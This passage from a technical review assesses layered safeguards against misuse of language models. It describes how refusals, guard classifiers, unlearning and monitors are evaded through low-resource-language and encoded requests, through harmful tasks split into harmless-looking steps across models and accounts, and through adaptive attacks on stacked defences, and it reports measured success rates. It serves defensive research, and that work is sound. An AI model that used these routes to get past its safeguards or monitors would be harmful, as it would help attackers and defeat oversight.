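The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the bypass CJS-0.

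The severity rating depends on how much a bypass adds to what is already available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same behaviour today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that the June bypass gave users nothing beyond what weaker models offer, the bypass would also score CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. That score makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it doesn't show how many safeguards failed. A technique that gets past all of them to reach a trivial flaw might also reach a serious one. Techzine, with limited knowledge of the details, agreed that the bypass was minor at most. But it pointed out that OpenAI was not among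 the named partners and warned that Anthropic could benefit from writing the industry's rules.

### A new classifier and more false positives

Anthropic called the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it tested or how much they varied, and the figure does not cover other ways of reframing a task. A classifier can do much worse on requests unlike those in its training data, as Karne's retrained guard did on outside sets of harmful requests.

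The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions, including the one the Amazon researchers got past, are "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic promised to keep reducing false positives, and in August it changed Fable's separate biology classifier.

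Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's own tests. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the change to the safeguards may do little more than move an attacker to a different model. It would be more useful against flaws that Opus cannot find, if the classifier recognises those requests too. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but one that sees only the request may not recognise them, because a user can ask for code to be fixed in the same words whether the flaw is trivial or one that no other model could find.

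### Why removing the knowledge would be hard

If Fable had lacked Mythos's hacking skills, a reframed request could not have elicited them. But to repair a security flaw, a model has to read the code, notice how an unexpected input could make it misbehave, and work out a change that prevents this. An attacker also needs the first two steps. Anthropic notes that an attacker can sometimes use the finished patch to build an exploit, too.

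Filtering pretraining data is easiest when the dangerous knowledge is in documents with few other uses. Skill at finding software flaws probably comes largely from ordinary material on programming, debugging and how computers handle memory, and a model trained without that material would be a poor programmer. Unlearning has a similar problem because examples of finding flaws to exploit overlap with examples of finding flaws to fix. Moussouris argues that removing this capability from a model would inevitably make it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

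Removal might be more practical for narrower subjects such as building ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It would still leave the general skill of finding flaws, the skill at issue in June. Anthropic also wants Mythos's users to have all of the model's abilities, so it would need a separate version for Fable. Filtering would mean training that version from scratch. Unlearning could start from a copy of Mythos and would probably cost less, but if the unlearning were shallow, a reframed request might still bring the knowledge out.

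## Encoded requests and requests in low-resource languages

Karne's softened requests were all in English. A user can instead leave the harmful aim explicit and translate the request into a language such as Swahili, or write it in a code that the model can decode. The model may understand such a request even though its refusal training does not lead it to refuse and its guards do not flag the text as harmful.

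*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this kind of failure mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast collection of text in many languages and formats, but developers then train it to refuse using far fewer examples, most of them in ordinary English. If a harmful request is in a language or encoding that the model understands but those examples don't cover, the model can follow it without having learned to refuse.

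The same explanation applies to safety classifiers and unlearning. A safety classifier is usually a language model trained on labelled examples, and if those are mostly in English, it also works less well in other languages. Unlearning that uses only English examples may leave the knowledge available in other languages. A single request in Swahili could then get past all three safeguards because they were all trained mostly on English.

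Early results fitted this account. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got harmful requests past GPT-4 by translating them into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The 2024 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* gives encoded instructions as another example. Recent evidence is much stronger for languages than for encodings.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

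In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 requests in each of ten languages to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to each request from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 graded the answers as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, one researcher agreed with its grades 93% of the time and another 97%.

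An attack success rate does not show whether a failure came from a weak model, a difficult request or the language. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The symbols have these meanings:

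- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%.
- θ (theta) is the model's general safety, and δ (delta) adjusts it for the language.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the language's effect on all requests, and τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this request in this language.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

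In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model answers safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If γ and τ are each 0.5 in Swahili and δ is still zero, the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. The raw rates would fall by the same amount if γ were 1 and τ were 0, but that case would require work on Swahili in general, while the first would require work on this request. To tell such cases apart, the researchers fixed the scale using the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages.

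Between 2.3% and 28.1% of answers were unsafe, depending on the configuration. Contrary to what earlier work would predict, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand does not fully explain Grok's lower rate in Bengali, because only 2.2% of its answers showed any sign of it. With a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes the reversal.

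The GPT models came closer to the expected pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Those two languages also had the largest shares of requests whose own difficulty, τ, was larger than the language's general effect. Among requests not used to fix the scale, the share was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it, produced extreme values.

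The study has limits as evidence about safeguards in use today. Most of the models were small, fast ones that their developers have since replaced. A grader judged 45 of the 315 requests to be harmless or mostly harmless, so some refusals may have been mistakes. The study also scored only the answers that commercial services returned, so it cannot show how a model and a separate guard fail together.

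### Translated requests to newer open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested more recent open models in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful requests in English and blanked out the words that made each one harmful. A language model translated the remaining text and filled the blanks with harmful terms in the new language. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms gave a matching set of requests that the models should answer.

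| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have found no failures. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. Qwen and GPT-OSS resisted nearly all harmful requests in every language, but GPT-OSS also refused almost a third of the matched harmless requests. The last column may overstate how often models refused harmless requests, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

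The same Gemma model answered 340 of Karne's 647 indirectly worded requests in English. The two experiments used different requests and graders, and Karne gave the model eight chances to answer while Neuwinger and colleagues gave it one. Even so, the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the model is much more vulnerable to indirect wording than to translation.

Tests that rely on machine translation may understate the risk. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simple translation no longer works well as an attack on models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But when human translators replaced Google Translate, attack success rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. The earlier rates in those languages were low because of poor translations, not better safeguards.

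*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that government AI institutes ran in ten languages with human graders. They tested two older open models, and for both, results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection was weakest against a set of jailbreak prompts. Some of these prompts used disguised text, but the test did not isolate the effect of the disguise.

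### Guards outside English

Guards' performance also varies by language, especially for small guards. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested several guards on 100 plainly harmful requests. Its scores appear to be F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. Because every request is harmful, these scores convert directly into the number of requests flagged.

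| Guard | Flagged in English, of 100 | Flagged in Bengali, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 98 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 98 | 91 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 52 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 83 | 74 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion parameters | 97 | 85 |

The two versions of Llama Guard look equally good in English, but in Bengali the smaller one misses 39 requests and the larger one misses nine. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports a similar effect of size in guards that check AI agents' actions. Translating the user's request made some small guards miss more attacks but barely affected leading commercial models.

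None of these studies tests a model and its guard on the same translated requests, so they do not measure ρ, the correlation between the two layers' misses. A rough calculation can still show how language creates a correlation. Suppose half of all harmful requests are in English and half in Bengali, and a developer pairs Olmo with the smaller Llama Guard. The guard misses 2% in English and 39% in Bengali. Suppose also that Olmo answers none of the English requests and answers the Bengali ones at its average rate for translated requests, 13.7%.

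Over the whole mix, Olmo then fails on 6.9% of requests and the guard on 20.5%, so 1.4% would get past both if their misses were independent. But all the joint failures are in Bengali, where 5.3% of requests get past both (0.137 × 0.39), even if their misses are independent within that language. The true rate for the mix is therefore 2.7%, about twice what independence across the whole mix would give, and ρ is about 0.12. An attacker who writes only in Bengali succeeds 5.3% of the time, but would succeed 1.2% of the time against the larger Llama Guard.

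### Screening documents instead of requests

Pretraining data filtering removes documents before training, so translating or encoding a request cannot recover knowledge that the filter kept out. But a filter built around English examples may leave hazardous pages in the training data if they are in Russian or Bengali, or in unusual formats. Unlike a guard, the filter doesn't face attackers who can find out which languages it handles badly and then use them, except in hosted fine-tuning, where a customer supplies the documents and may encode them.

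A missed document matters more if the model can use its content in other languages. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They trained open models on a set of facts, many about invented people, in one language at a time, and then tested them in 174 combinations of language and script. Training raised the average probability that a model assigned to the correct answer by 0.82 when the question and answer were in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were.

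A hazardous Russian document that a filter misses could therefore help someone who asks in English and is willing to translate a Russian answer. The guards and refusal training may still catch the English request. The worst case is a request in the same poorly covered language as the document, because the filter, the refusal training and the guards could then all fail for the same reason. These experiments trained finished models repeatedly on short facts, so a single page among billions in pretraining would probably have a weaker effect.

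A developer can test for this gap before training by translating known hazardous documents and checking how many the filter removes. This test would suit any filter developed mainly in English, including the one built for the 6.9-billion-parameter models discussed later.

### Unlearning in English only

Developers usually use English examples for unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested how far unlearning in English carries over to other languages. They taught an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, facts about invented authors in one of five languages, then trained it in English to reply that it did not know some of those facts. The table gives scores out of 100 for answers that match the correct one in meaning, with questions asked in the language used to teach the facts.

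| Language of learning and questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German and Turkish, which share a script with English. It had little effect in Russian and none in Chinese. Other work also finds that forgetting spreads unevenly across languages, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that it can carry well from one language to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

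The risk is smaller for facts that the model learned only in English. On questions about these facts in the other four languages, the model scored 10 to 15 before unlearning and 4 to 10 afterwards. English-only unlearning is therefore most likely to fail on knowledge that the training data also contained in other languages. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) tested models that had learned the same facts in several languages. After English unlearning, one model still gave 98% to 100% of the exact answers in the other languages. It also gave 87% to 92% of them in English, so this result mostly reflects a weak unlearning method rather than a difference between languages.

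Skow and colleagues controlled for this by stopping each method only once it had removed about 95% of the facts in the language used for unlearning. One method, RMU, was introduced by the creators of WMDP and disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted material. When both question and answer were in another language, RMU removed 63.5% of the access to the facts on average, and it removed at least 90% in only 18% of languages. In the worst language, about three-quarters of the access remained. The remaining access was often small in absolute terms, because the facts had not carried over well to those languages before unlearning.

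Unlearning can fail when a question is written in a different script, which is the closest case here to an encoded request. In one example, the researchers unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in ordinary Hindi script.

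Xiang and colleagues examined their models' layers to find out why. Unlearning had barely changed the early layers, where the languages share a common representation, and had mostly altered the later ones, which turn that representation into words. A single adjustment to the activations restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. Making that adjustment requires access to the weights, but anyone who can prompt a model can change the language of a question. Both results suggest that the unlearning was shallow. Neither study used weapons-related knowledge, so it is still uncertain how far unlearning WMDP subjects in English carries over to other languages.

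In Skow and colleagues' experiments, unlearning in every language increased the damage to the model's knowledge of other facts and to its writing in many languages. They propose unlearning in a few languages whose combined effect should reach the rest. Compared with uniform selection, this reduced the remaining languages' access to the removed knowledge by 8% to 27%, but much of that access remained.

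### Translating first, checking answers and training on more languages

A system could decode each request or translate it into English before a guard reads it, so that the guard works in its strongest language. None of the studies here compares a guard with and without this step. Native speakers who checked 945 translated requests for Zhang and colleagues found problems in 11%, including some that had lost their harmful meaning. Translation into English could cause the same loss. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that well-aligned models tend to refuse to translate harmful requests, so a developer would need a translator that does not refuse, or would have to treat its refusal as a warning.

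The advantage of decoding is that it can recover the exact original text if the code is known. But the system first has to detect that the text is encoded, and it can miss a code that its developer did not expect.

Checking the model's answer with a guard helps most when the user asks in Swahili and the model replies in English. If the reply is also in Swahili, the guard has the same difficulty with it as with the request. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared guards' verdicts on models' answers with human judgements, using 50 harmful prompts in each language. Qwen Guard agreed with the humans on every answer in Korean but on only 70% in Swahili, and Gemma Guard agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. The samples are small, and the figures do not show how many of the disagreements were harmful answers that the guard missed.

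Training on more languages has the best evidence. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small models first on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The table compares each model before and after both stages. The last column shows the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Attack success across languages | Matched harmless requests refused | Maths score |
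|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell almost as much in languages missing from the training data, so a developer may not need examples in every language. But all three models got worse at maths, and Olmo began to refuse many more harmless requests. The same template process also produced the training and test requests, which probably makes the results look better than they should. On PolyTox, an outside test of toxic output in several languages, Apertus and Llama did slightly worse after training.

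Guards also benefit from multilingual training data. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares two guards built on the same base model and reports an average F1 score across languages of 81.7 for the one trained on multilingual data and 64.2 for the one trained in English. As with Karne's retrained guard, the harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can learn to give text in a non-Latin script a higher harm score whatever its content, and its developers built their multilingual data to prevent this.

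Training a model and its guard on the same translations will improve both, but may leave them weak in the same remaining languages. A developer could apply Littlewood and Strigini's advice on tailored diversity by testing the model first and then choosing the guard's extra training data from the languages in which the model fails most often.

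## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking questions

A bakery tells its staff never to give out the recipe for its best-known cake. A rival comes in on different days and asks whether the cake contains almonds, whether it needs to stay in the fridge and how long it takes to bake. The staff rightly answer, because customers with allergies or a party to plan ask the same questions. The rival then combines the answers to work out a good part of the recipe.

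In a decomposition attack on a language model, the attacker similarly splits a task that the model would refuse into questions that it may properly answer, then assembles the answers elsewhere. The softened and translated requests in earlier sections were still harmful, so a safeguard that missed one had made a mistake. Here, each exchange is acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judges one exchange at a time correctly allows them all. Blocking the question about almonds would break the safeguard's own rules and fail the customer with an allergy. Refusal training and classifiers can therefore both fail to stop the attack even when they work as intended.

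### Safe models in combination

One model can answer the questions and another can assemble the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A capable model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards will do the harmful part.

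In one test, each of 300 tasks called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and an open model, Llama 2 70B, then added it. Together they succeeded on 43% of the tasks. Opus alone succeeded on none, and Llama alone on 2%, or 3% when it did both steps. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

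Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from permitted answers. They used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe. A small open model put related questions to a larger one, with Llama Guard 3 screening both the questions and the answers, and then chose among the original options. Their measure is

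leakage = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the small model gives the correct option before and after the attack. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 80% scores about 0.93, and no change scores zero.

When Mistral 7B split the biology questions into harmless-looking ones, leakage averaged 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak that tried to get the whole answer at once. Out of about six exchanges per attack, the guard flagged an average of 0.34, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, the difference in leakage with Mistral 7B could have been due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any safeguard that limits this leakage makes the model less useful to harmless users.

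### Results on newer models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) produced a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, with 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and small open models usually got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, one of those small models, split each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

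| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5 scores below chance when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the fairer comparison is with Qwen alone, which did little better than guessing. Splitting outperformed jailbreaks most clearly against GPT-5, even though GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions. It evidently flagged many of them as suspicious, but the attacker could do without those answers. Llama Guard 3 did little better than guessing at telling pieces of harmful questions from pieces of permitted ones.

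The same thing happens with agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each one whole. Another model then split each task into about six steps, and the researchers cleared the conversation between steps. Those six agents then refused a step in 6% to 17% of the tasks and completed 43% to 68% of the tasks, up from at most 3%. Part of this effect comes from disguise, because the split instructions also left out details that would have revealed the harm.

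Three guards that checked each step separately passed about 97% of the steps. If two layers each pass 97% of steps, at least 94% of steps get past both, whatever the correlation between the layers. Choosing a second guard with different weaknesses therefore helps little if it also checks each step separately.

### Following a conversation or an account

A monitor can instead read the steps together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations in which a user leads an agent through a harmful task in three to thirteen requests. When monitors could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, one that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. But a 10% false positive rate is ten times the rate in Karne's tests, and few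 services could accept it.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the task. For monitors that judged the agent's actions, it did so in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations, mostly because they flagged too early. An early flag still stops an attack, but it may be triggered by preparations that an honest user would also make. With most underlying models, these monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

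An attacker can evade a monitor that checks each conversation separately by opening a new one for each question, so a service may need to monitor the whole account. Brown and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. A monitor that keeps only the latest prompts soon loses the important ones if the attacker adds many innocent questions. Keeping the most suspicious prompts helped, but enough innocent questions still raised the false positive rate sharply.

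### Work spread over many accounts

Attackers can also divide the work among accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small tasks that looked defensive, and the company later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

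The researchers reproduced this kind of attack by having an open model, gpt-oss-120b, divide difficult security exercises among GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall goal. The open model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

The researchers' own monitor groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together. The main test counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of the attack's requests.

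| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helps in both cases. But the researchers report that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and probably far fewer than one in a hundred conversations on real services are harmful.

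*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to fix. If the bakery gets three phone calls with one question each, they may come from three customers or from one rival with three phones. The calls are the same in both cases, so the bakery can't tell which it is by analysing them.

Sun and colleagues calculated how well even an ideal monitor could do. Suppose that 91 harmful tasks need 365 steps in all, and that for each step one harmless user asks for the same thing. The monitor knows exactly what each answer provides, but not who will combine the answers. To stop a task it must block one of the steps, and because it cannot tell the attacker's request from the harmless user's, it must treat both alike. If the attacker tries each step once, the lowest success rate that the monitor can guarantee across the tasks is

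attack success rate = 1 − B/D

Here B is the average number of harmless requests the monitor blocks, and D = 91 is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. That is 25% of the 365 harmless requests. If the service lets the monitor block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attacks succeed 96% of the time.

They then tested ten policies on programming tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The hardest test used unfamiliar kinds of task and about a dozen harmless matches for each of the attacker's requests. Every policy that kept to the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor for traffic without account identities, beat three other defences in its original evaluation but blocked nothing within these limits. An adapted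 version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts also blocked nothing.

That monitor probably did better in its original test because the background was general coding and web traffic, with few requests that matched the attack's steps. When Sun and colleagues included only one matching harmless request for each attack request, the best policy within the limits let 40% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 84% within five. How well such monitoring works therefore depends heavily on how many innocent people ask for the same pieces. The researchers chose that number for these experiments and did not measure it in real traffic.

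### Identity checks and cooperation between providers

A service could require payment or proof of identity to make new accounts harder to get. In the case most favourable to the defender, harmless users return under recognisable accounts while the attacker always arrives under a new one. Sun and colleagues found that blocking certain requests from newcomers could then stop every attack while also blocking 0.8% of matching harmless requests. But with a 1% limit on blocked requests, 37% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could try each step twice, and 92% succeeded with sixteen tries. The service would have to limit retries as well as check identities.

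Identity checks also reduce privacy and exclude people who cannot or will not provide documents. A service could require the checks only for its most dangerous functions, but this would not help against an attacker who needs only answers to ordinary questions.

Providers could also compare records of suspicious activity. None of these studies tests that, but it might reveal an attacker who sends pieces of one task to several companies, if the companies can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. It would miss anything the attacker runs on a downloaded model. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an open model did the only obviously harmful step and the commercial provider received a normal programming request, so sharing that request with other providers would reveal nothing. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test new models in combination with others and repeat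 the tests as more models appear.

### What knowledge removal adds

Monitoring depends on working out who is asking and why, but a model cannot reveal a fact it never learned, whichever account the question comes from. If a harmful task depends on such a fact and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere, the attack fails no matter how many innocent questions the model answers.

Knowledge removal does not help when a harmful task requires only general knowledge. A filter should keep each piece of that knowledge, because the harm lies only in how the pieces are combined. Barez and colleagues warned that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge that it still has.

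The experiments did not test filtered or unlearned models, but their tasks suggest where removal could help. The 50 biology questions were adapted from WMDP, and the small model did much better than guessing only when it had a stronger model's answers. Some of those answers probably contained specialised facts that a filter could have kept out. The agent tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* consist of steps such as querying a database or sending a message, and Sun and colleagues' tasks consist of programming functions that harmless users also request. Removing the knowledge behind either would make a model useless for normal work.

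An attacker may also have all the facts but lack the skill to combine them. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none, so it was safe only because it lacked skill. This protection weakens as open models improve. In the test by Jones and colleagues, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B as the model paired with Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate from 4% to 43%.

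Knowledge removal cannot easily take away the skill of splitting questions, because people use it for harmless problems too. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues used 700 harmless examples to train Qwen to split questions. With this training and more questions per task, Qwen's success with o3 rose from 52% to 69%.

Removing a fact from a model also withholds it from harmless users who need it, a drawback similar to the one in Sun and colleagues' calculation. The best fact to remove is therefore one that the harmful task requires and that few other people ask about. Removing such a fact, where one exists, could stop a divided task with little loss to other users, provided that the attacker cannot get the fact from another model or paste in a document that explains it.

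A developer could test this by running the same decomposition attack, with the same helper model, against a model trained on filtered data and an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. If the attack does equally well against both, the filter has not removed a piece that the attacker needed. If it does worse against the filtered model, the developer can give the helper the missing facts and rerun the test. A recovery would show that missing facts, rather than a general loss of skill, had weakened the attack.

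## Seven stacked safeguards measured together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often an attacker gets past all seven safeguards in a stack. Their automated attacker adapted its prompts to each safeguard in turn, and then to the whole stack. Karne's figures for the overlap between a model and its monitors, by contrast, came from requests that nobody had adapted to a particular monitor.

The researchers tested the safeguards on two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna rarely refuses requests, while Llama-2 refuses them very often. The attacker tried to make the models produce 100 harmful behaviours listed in a public test set. The researchers ran every attack three times from independent random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. The figures below are for Vicuna unless otherwise stated.

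Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often treat as one:

- Can an attacker reach the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- What can an attacker achieve against the assembled stack?

### Each safeguard alone

The main attack searches for fluently worded prompts. The second attack uses a language model to rewrite the request and gets far fewer tries. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered because a safeguard blocked them or the model refused.

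| Safeguard | What it does | Success, main attack | Success, second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual patterns of tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations early in the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
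| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a vote over garbled copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard (Llama Guard 3) | Classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard provided almost all of the protection against the main attack. The aggregator added a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Four of those five were filters and probes with thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, which is not especially lenient by the usual standard.

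### Correlation without any safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards fail on the same behaviours. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 behaviours the attack elicited. For every pair of safeguards, they then calculated ρ, the correlation used in the two-layer formula, between these records. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, ρ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

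The researchers also ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the average correlation between those runs was 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, two runs both succeed on about 67 of the 100 behaviours, compared with about 55 if the runs were independent. Shared weaknesses between safeguards cannot explain this overlap, because these runs had none. The figures above are therefore weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they appear on their own.

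Five of the 15 pairs had correlations above 0.62, by at most 0.03, and the other ten were below it. That excess is much smaller than the spread among the three comparisons that produced the 0.62, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair fails together more often than two runs of the attack succeed together on an unprotected model. It also does not show that the safeguards are independent, since independent safeguards would have a ρ near zero.

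The six pairs that include the guard had correlations near zero, between 0.01 and 0.11, but the guard stopped so many attempts that there were hardly any failures left to compare. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the guard has different weaknesses from the other safeguards.

Grading errors could also distort these correlations. The automated grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of the answers it judged twice. One of the researchers therefore labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and called more of them harmful than the graders had. Using those labels instead, the correlation between unprotected runs was 0.59, and no pair of safeguards that excluded the guard had a higher correlation.

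### Difficulty as a rival explanation

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs, safeguards with nothing in common could still fail on the same behaviours because those are easy to elicit. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model of this:

P(success) = σ(α + u)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the formula for safety across languages. Each safeguard has its own α, which measures how much it lets through, and u, which is the same for all of them, measures how easy the behaviour is to elicit.

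The fitted values of u had a standard deviation of 2.73. If an attack has a 50% chance of getting past a given safeguard on a behaviour of average difficulty, it has a 94% chance on a behaviour one standard deviation easier and a 6% chance on one a standard deviation harder. The choice of behaviour accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded.

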